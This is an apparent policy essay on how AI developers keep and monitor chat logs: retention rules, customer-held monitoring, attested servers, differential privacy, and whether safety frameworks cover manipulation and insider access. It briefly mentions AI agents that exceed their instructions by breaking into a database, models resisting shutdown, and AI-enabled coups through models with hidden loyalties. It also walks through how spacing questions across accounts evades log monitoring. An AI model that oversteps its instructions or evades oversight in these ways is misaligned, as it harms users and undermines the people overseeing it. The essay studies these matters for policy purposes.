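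By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in some circumstances, such as when an automatic system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. After 30 days the company deletes everything except flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

The rule also applies when customers use the models through other companies' clouds. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers can't use Fable 5 until they turn on a setting that, according to AWS's *Data retention*, instructs Amazon to retain data and share it with the model's developer. Anthropic's help page, however, states that the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, so customers would have reason to ask which description is right.

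Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it.

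On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention on its frontier models. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a way for customers to hold the logs themselves, and it let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system was ready. That exemption does not cover the Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The default retention period is still thirty days.

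### Monitoring logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, monitoring software reads a rolling window of this text for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen login details. When the software finds a pattern, it creates an alert, called a "Safety Case", for the customer's security team to investigate. The alert contains no prompts or replies. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations, and neither company trains on them, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The software also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions,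 for example by breaking into a database to finish a task.

OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. As OpenAI explained in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal a penalty can choose to show OpenAI the text. OpenAI also offers to store the text, encrypted with keys that its staff do not have.

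The DeepLearning.AI article objects that "our employees can't see it" is different from "our systems can't see it". The developer's own software has to unlock the text to scan it, and the developer decides what counts as unsafe. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since released a technical paper on its system, which is not an independent audit.

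Another weakness is that Anthropic sends flags directly to the customer. This makes sense if the culprit is a rogue employee or someone using stolen credentials, but it would be useless if the customer were a front like the Social Research Center. OpenAI at least learns the type of activity and can close the account. Both companies choose which customers are eligible, which should exclude most fronts.

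Dana can't use any of this. OpenAI built its system for business and API customers, and people on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing settings. Even ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which doesn't appear in a user's history, kept conversations for up to 30 days when Mireshghallah and Li checked in 2025.

### Servers that a phone can check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute gives ordinary users stronger protection. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Apple's servers, which use the text only to answer and do not make it accessible to Apple, according to Axios. Apple published the design in 2024. A phone verifies a server as follows:

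1. Apple adds a digital fingerprint of each version of the server software to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple cannot secretly change old entries. It also publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. When a server starts, its security chip takes the fingerprint of the software that is running and creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the chip.
3. The server sends the phone a signed statement, called an attestation, with the fingerprint and the public key. The signature traces back to a secret that Apple built into the chip.
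4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the request with the server's public key and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
6. The server decrypts the request, answers it, encrypts the reply and deletes the text.

Apple can see that requests arrive and roughly how large they are, but not who sent them or what they contain. Meta's Incognito Chat works in a similar way, according to Axios. Meta also described a comparable system for WhatsApp in 2025.

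The same kind of check can protect the developer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which a server must prove what software it runs before it receives the key to the model. The server then decrypts the model only inside protected memory, so staff at the company that owns the machine cannot copy the model.

Users still have to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that some Intel servers use to prove what software they are running. Whoever runs a data centre has the physical access this attack needs. The researchers did not break Apple's chips, but Apple makes the chip, writes the software and signs the attestation, so users depend heavily on one company.

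With sealed servers, the developer also loses most of what makes logs useful, and its investigators have no transcript to read. A safety classifier can run inside the sealed server and block a request, but it keeps no record of the request afterwards. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such systems can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

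### Why removing names is not enough

Developers also promise to remove identifying details before staff or researchers see a chat. The AOL case that OpenAI cited against the publishers is the classic example of how this can fail. AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. User 4417749 searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people called Arnold. Reporters used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers.

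Chats make it easier to identify people because users explain their circumstances, and AI has greatly reduced the work involved. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their work, with identifying details removed. Tianshi Li, who co-wrote the review of chatbot policies with Mireshghallah, gave 24 interviews with scientists to ordinary language models that could search the web. In six cases, the models found the scientific work the person had described, which revealed its authors.

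Even with the name and clinic removed, Dana's chat might still mention Leeds, which has about 800,000 people. If one in 200 of them is a bookkeeper, 4,000 people remain. If one in 1,000 of those is waiting for a biopsy result that week (both fractions are invented), four remain, and a colleague could probably pick out Dana. The lawyers who received 20 million chats in the *New York Times* case could, in principle, narrow down who wrote some of them in the same way.

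### Summaries that hide individual chats

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises how people use Claude without showing analysts any conversations. Claude writes a short description of each chat, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title. The system discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the rest for anything that might identify a person. An analyst might see what share of chats are about debugging websites, but not who wrote them.

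Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam meant to raise websites in search rankings. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but the repetition across accounts did. To remove the network, Anthropic had to trace the group back to its accounts, so Clio hides individuals from analysts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. Clio also needs stored chats, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero-retention agreements. Because Clio drops small groups, it would miss misuse by three or four people.

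### Differential privacy

Clio reduces the chance that a summary will expose someone but offers no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, does. Take two collections of records, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes Dana. A procedure M, which adds random noise to its results, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

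Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Nobody can then learn much about Dana from the result, because it would have been almost as likely without Dana's data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

Suppose OpenAI wants to publish how many users asked about biopsies last week, and the true number is 1,000. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so OpenAI can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. Suppose a snooper thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana is one of those users.

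| ε | 95% of published counts fall within | The most the snooper's 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 of the true number | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 99% |

At ε = 0.5 the published figure might be 997 or 1,004, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. But ε adds up across releases. If OpenAI published a count like this every day for a month, and Dana could appear in all of them, the total ε could reach 15, a level that offers almost no privacy.

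Adding noise to the published count protects Dana from people who read it, but not from OpenAI, which still has the chats. Each user's phone could add the noise before sending anything, but with a million users and ε = 1, the typical error in a count would then be around 960, compared with about 1.4 if OpenAI added the noise.

Developers can also train models with differential privacy, but this makes the models much less capable. Google reported that VaultGemma, a small model it trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The method is also unsuited to catching criminals, because it is designed to keep any one person's behaviour from showing in the output.

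### Models on the user's own device

If Dana asked about the hospital letter using a model running on a laptop, the developer would see none of the conversation. The same is true when an employer runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers. Dana would get somewhat worse answers, because the strongest models need far more computing power than a laptop has. The developer would also get no feedback.

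The developer would also be unable to detect misuse. A determined attacker can run an open model on rented computers, so monitoring ChatGPT or Claude mostly protects against misuse that requires capabilities open models don't yet have. But attackers still use the monitored services, as the Russian and Iranian operatives did.

### Four accounts over thirty days

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A gang could spread such questions, each of which any IT consultant might ask, over four accounts paid for with the same card. On day 2, it could use account A to ask whether an old file-transfer program has known flaws. On day 9, it could use account B to ask how IT departments install remote-access software.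 It could then use account C on day 17 to ask which security products detect that software, and account D on day 26 to ask how much a certain manufacturer loses for each day its factory stops.

| Design | What the developer can see | Would it catch the gang? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs kept for 30 days | Everything | Probably, if software or staff connect the accounts |
| Zero retention, checks in passing | Each exchange for a moment, then at most a score | Probably not |
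| Logs held by the customer | Little or nothing beyond the type and severity of an alert | Probably, if one customer owns all four accounts |
| Sealed servers | Encrypted traffic | No |
| Clio | Descriptions of large groups | No, though it might catch hundreds of accounts |
| Differentially private counts | Approximate totals | No |
| Model on the gang's own computer | Nothing | No |

The gang could avoid detection even in the ordinary logs by spacing out its questions. If it left 20 days between questions, a 30-day window would never contain more than two of them. A developer could keep logs for longer, but it would also hold every innocent user's chats for longer.

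Connecting the accounts does not prove anything either. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 2,000 work in computer security and ask all four questions in a normal month, while five others ask them because they are planning an attack. Only five of the 2,005 people flagged for this pattern, or 0.25%, would be planning an attack. A bank's security team can quickly tell which of its staff are paid to test its defences. Consumers have no such team, so OpenAI's staff might have to read the chats of 2,000 innocent people to find the other five.

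## Whether safety frameworks should cover conversation data

Anthropic's thirty-day retention rule came out of its safety planning. In February 2026 the company set a public goal of deciding which customers should get zero data retention, because offering it to everyone "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), staff finished an internal report on 29 March, and on 5 May the company decided not to set a follow-up goal. It explained that it had already started a major project on retention for certain future models and that a public deadline would not help. The new rule took effect five weeks later.

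Anthropic's safety framework already covers conversation logs, since its roadmap treats them as something a developer should keep for longer. Frameworks could also limit what a developer does with the logs.

### What the current documents contain

A safety framework is a set of rules a developer publishes on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. All three were voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's AI Act partly to them.

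California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, secure their systems and govern themselves, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers that break their own published commitments face fines, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. In Europe, developers can follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

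The companies' current safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Much of their security effort goes toward protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards.

| Document | User conversations | Manipulation | Misuse by insiders | What the security rules protect |
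|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rules | No threshold | Recommends that the industry restrict everyone up to the chief executive, once AI can automate research | Mainly weights and model training |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Customer data is a "critical asset" | A risk category with no levels | Screening, training and monitoring of staff | Detailed rules for weights, general ones for customer data |
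| Google, April 2026 | No rules | An "exploratory" critical level | Judges its ordinary controls sufficient | Weights |
| EU code, July 2025 | Developers must monitor models after release | One of four risks that developers must assess | Controls to stop insiders taking weights | Unreleased weights |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No rules | Not part of "catastrophic risk" | Controls to stop insiders taking weights, and protection for whistleblowers | Unreleased weights |

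OpenAI comes closest to protecting logs, since it lists customer data beside model weights and training data. But the safeguards it describes, such as approval by several people and detailed access records, are for weights. The EU code gives a regulator the most grounds to act. Its definition of harmful manipulation mentions personalised targeting, and the other risks it tells developers to consider include threats to privacy and the concentration of power.

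The company documents also do not clearly cover a developer that uses its own chatbot to sway its users. Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm, and OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

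Under its new rules, OpenAI would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning political campaigns from using its products and investigating influence operations.

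The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to do much of the work of resisting persuasion but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, about the company's reasoning, and its output called the reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

Google, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). When reporters asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative pointed to new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In April 2026 Google raised the security it recommends for models that reach this level, to better protect them from insiders and well-funded criminals.

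In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back into its safety documents with a new framework written to meet European and Californian requirements. It probably did so because of the EU code. The framework defines three levels of danger for cyberattacks, with examples, but none for manipulation, so no level of manipulation would oblige OpenAI to act under it. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework, which does not track persuasion, remains "the foundation" of its approach. According to Anthropic's summary, its compliance framework for California covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation.

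OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than tests beforehand, which makes stored conversations its main defence against manipulation. Monitoring suits cases like the Russian influence campaign, whose operatives described their work in their own chats. It is much less suited to detecting a chatbot that gently steers millions of people, because each conversation could look harmless and the company monitoring them might itself be responsible for the steering.

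### What a test without memory could miss

Google's critical level describes a model that changes beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions", so a single chat with someone the model has no information about is a poor test of it. Google DeepMind (2026) described its test method in March. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a chatbot with explicit steering, or a chatbot with non-explicit steering. They then measure attitudes again and see what people do. None of the three conditions varies how much information the chatbot has about the participant, although the product that people use may remember years of conversation.

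The frameworks already contain principles that would justify testing with memory. Google tries to test models with the software that people are likely to build around them, which includes memory. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also promises to update its safety report on a model if connecting the model to other OpenAI systems "materially" increases risk. Giving ChatGPT access to a record of someone's apps and websites might well meet that condition.

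The main objection to covering conversation data is that personal information added only 0.43 points to an 8.5-point effect in the largest persuasion experiment. That result should lower expectations, but none of the models in the experiment had a real chat history. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If memory tripled a chatbot's influence over the most suggestible 2% of users and did nothing to the rest, the shift among that 2% would rise from 8.5 points to 25.5. The average would rise by only 0.34 points, less than the gain the experiment found.

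This is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't show what the test would find. If memory again added little, even among people who seem vulnerable, developers could reasonably stop testing its effect until the memory systems changed.

### A few people with everyone's conversations

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse, but AI systems could replace many of them. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and leaders who keep the strongest capabilities for themselves.

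All three come from controlling models, and conversation logs are at most a supplement. Someone trying to take power would want to know which officials had secrets, which generals were unhappy and who was organising protests, and some of those people will have revealed this to a chatbot.

Until recently, the work of reading so much text would have protected the people who wrote it. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is a legislator, judge, senior official or political journalist, and that each of these 120,000 people has exchanged 100,000 tokens with it. A model that charges $1 per million tokens could read all 12 billion tokens for $12,000. All these figures except the number of users are invented, but the cost would have to be hundreds of times higher to deter a government or a billionaire. The same job would take hundreds of human readers, any of whom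 might object or talk to a reporter.

Smaller abuses have already happened at other companies. American prosecutors say that in 2015 a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia, including those of critics of its government, although his job didn't require access to users' data. He left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested. In 2022 a jury convicted another former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. The two men could reach mostly contact details and internet addresses, and the Saudi government could have learned much more from chat logs.

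An insider could also have influence without reading any logs. Dorri and Zwick call the power that comes from superior memory "latent", because people who expect a company to remember everything may censor themselves even if it never uses the record against them. For example, a journalist might avoid asking a chatbot about its developer's chief executive.

Anthropic's framework goes furthest on insiders. It recommends that, once AI systems can automate the work of whole research teams, every frontier developer adopt an internal usage policy, with controls strong enough that neither contractors nor the chief executive can get around it. The recommendation concerns what insiders could do with models, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic is also working towards central records of its AI development, which AI would search for suspicious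 behaviour by staff, with a target date of 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The same system could cover staff searches of users' conversations, though these are not obviously part of "AI development".

Frameworks treat insiders mainly as people who might steal or misuse a model. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the danger it was concerned with came from large numbers of users getting unguarded access. That reasoning doesn't apply to conversation logs, because one employee with a search tool could do a lot of damage.

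Sceptics can fairly point out that no developer is known to have used chat logs to gain political power, and that anyone who controls a company's best models has better tools than old conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict and record at least some staff access to the logs. But they describe these protections mostly in privacy policies and help pages, which they can rewrite. By contrast, Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's safety framework, after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes each change.

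Covering conversation data in safety frameworks would also protect employees. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report violations of the law's requirements or specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. An employee who reported an executive for reading a senator's chats might not be covered under either category. The report would more plausibly count as reporting a violation if the company's California framework prohibited such access. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation.

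### Logs that a thief already has

Unlike a stolen password, which a company can reset, a stolen confession cannot be made secret again. In 2020, a hacker who had copied patient records from Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics in Finland, tried to extort money from the company and then from the patients. About 33,000 people were affected. The hacker published therapy notes online, and they were already in circulation when a court sent him to prison in 2024.

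Stolen weights, like stolen logs, cannot be recalled, and frameworks protect weights for that reason. But a thief needs expensive computers to run the largest models, and a stolen model loses much of its value as better ones appear. Anyone can read stolen logs on an ordinary computer. Logs become less useful for training as they age, but a record of a person's affair or abortion may be just as useful for blackmail ten years later.

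Whether such a theft would be a catastrophe depends on the definition. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. If a thief took the logs of all 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, an average loss of 84 cents each would total just over $1 billion. The law would still not cover the theft, because it counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control. A framework could define a severe breach more broadly. However, the obvious way to limit the harm from a breach, keeping fewer logs for less time, conflicts with Anthropic's reason for keeping more.

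### The case for leaving the frameworks alone

Privacy law already regulates conversation data. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data and, in most cases, to report a breach within 72 hours. Regulators can also impose fines heavier than any penalty under a safety framework. If companies wrote a second set of rules themselves, they might point to whichever set is weaker. Anthropic already puts legal requirements that go beyond its framework into separate documents, and it could do the same with logs.

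Regulators have been slow, as Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI showed, and privacy law does little to limit what a company learns from millions of conversations taken together. Even so, a framework would be a poor substitute for a regulator. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The case for frameworks is stronger when it comes to testing how a model behaves when it has someone's history, which privacy regulators rarely do.

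The more serious objection is that safety frameworks become weaker as they cover more risks. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and in June it proposed that governments require tests for "a defined set of catastrophic risks" (Anthropic, 2026). A short list is easier to enforce because executives who must answer for four risks can give each one attention, while those who must answer for twenty may only complete the paperwork.

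The commitments in existing safety frameworks are already hard to keep. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Its February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones might take the lead. A new category can also have little content, as with OpenAI's manipulation category, which has no levels. Google argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it doesn't recommend security measures that would seriously slow its work.

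The lists are growing anyway. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that builds better versions of itself, and that new Californian proposals include independent monitors inside laboratories. The objection to adding items is therefore best aimed at those with no test and no consequence.

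If safety frameworks should keep to a short list of catastrophic risks, they should not add a category called "conversation data". Retention periods, consent to training and the choice of adverts affect users, but they are not catastrophes, and other laws cover them. This objection is weaker against narrower additions to risks that frameworks already name. For example, manipulation tests could cover models that remember past conversations, and insider controls could extend to conversation logs, without lengthening the list.

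### Testing with realistic memory

A developer could recruit volunteers to donate their chat histories, much as Zaman and Garimella did, and randomly assign each volunteer to a version of the same chatbot with or without access to that history. Both versions would try to change volunteers' opinions on the same issue.

The cost depends mostly on how small a difference between the two groups the developer wants to detect. The number of people needed in each group is

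n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where d is the difference and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of people's opinion changes. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table assumes a spread of 20 points and a cost of £5 per person, both invented.

| Extra effect of memory (points) | People in each group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 33,900 | £339,000 |
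| 1 | 6,270 | £63,000 |
| 3 | 700 | £7,000 |
| 5 | 250 | £2,500 |

A safety test mainly has to rule out a large gain from memory, so it could be cheap. Detecting a small effect, as an advertiser might want to, costs far more. Running tests for weeks would add to the cost, as would recruiting enough vulnerable people to study them separately, which also raises ethical problems. The volunteers' histories would be another set of sensitive records to protect.

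### Limits on staff access

A framework could require staff to give a reason before opening a conversation, have a second person approve searches for a named user, and record every access in a log that nobody, including executives, can edit. Reviewers would check a random sample of the entries.

Suppose staff open 10,000 conversations a day, and one of them makes 50 improper searches. If reviewers check 1% of accesses, there is a 61% chance that they miss all 50 (0.99^50). If they check 5%, the chance falls to 8%. Checking 5% means 500 reviews a day, and at ten minutes each that is full-time work for about ten people. This is a small expense for a company the size of OpenAI, though approvals would also slow urgent investigations. The method would catch a curious employee or a spy like the one at Twitter more reliably than a chief executive who ordered the reviewers to ignore violations. Catching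 such an executive would require sending the records to someone the executive cannot dismiss.

### Separate stores for safety and product logs

Anthropic says it did not introduce thirty-day retention to train on business customers' data. Users would find this easier to believe if the company kept its safety logs in a separate store, with its own keys and staff, and barred the training and advertising teams from it. Dorri and Zwick recommend a similar principle, "contextual containment". Separation would stop the company from collecting data for safety and then using it for something else, though it would not detect anything by itself.

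Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system in which business customers hold their own logs, gives some idea of the cost. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who store the logs themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and for each time the monitoring software reads the data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they also have to staff the queue of alerts. For consumers like Dana, the developer would have to run and pay for the separate store. The developer would also give up some useful training data, including the flagged chats that Anthropic now uses to train its safety models.

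### Outside audits

Outside evaluators could check whether a company does what it promises without reading real people's conversations. At OpenAI, for example, they might create dummy accounts, plant an invented fact in each, delete half of the chats, and search the company's storage for the facts 31 days later. They could also plant facts in accounts with training switched off and search the training data for them. Such checks would detect broken deletion systems and ignored opt-outs, but would probably miss a company that recognised the dummy accounts and treated them differently.

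*OpenAI's Telemetry* proposes giving regulators and auditors limited, secure access to the measurements that companies already take of their products, which could also help companies meet the EU code's monitoring duty. These measurements can reveal what a company is trying to achieve. A company that closely tracks the length of conversations, for example, may start to optimise for it. The article also shows why auditors need the underlying records. When its author asked ChatGPT for his usage figures, it reported 24 active days in a month, but he counted 29 in his exported data.

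Anthropic's framework already sets terms for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see the reports nearly in full, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The framework requires a review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or if the trust requests one. Anthropic has also started to embed independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them. Having these evaluators cover conversation logs would cost relatively little, but it would give more people access to sensitive systems.

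### Published triggers

A trigger is a condition that obliges a developer to act once it is met. In August 2026, OpenAI showed how this can work when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could no longer rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to that conclusion only the night before.

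A developer could commit in advance to publish an assessment if memory added more than three points to a model's persuasive effect, if the model began using past chats to shape product recommendations in its replies, or if a breach exposed more than a million users' conversations. These triggers would cover a dangerous change in the model, a change in the business, and a security failure. Writing them down would be easy, but choosing meaningful numbers would be harder. Anthropic's researchers have studied the risk of automated research for years, yet the company revised its threshold for it in both April and July 2026. Nobody has yet proposed a tested threshold for what a chatbot can do with a person's history. A company that sets its own thresholds also has a reason to choose ones it will never reach.
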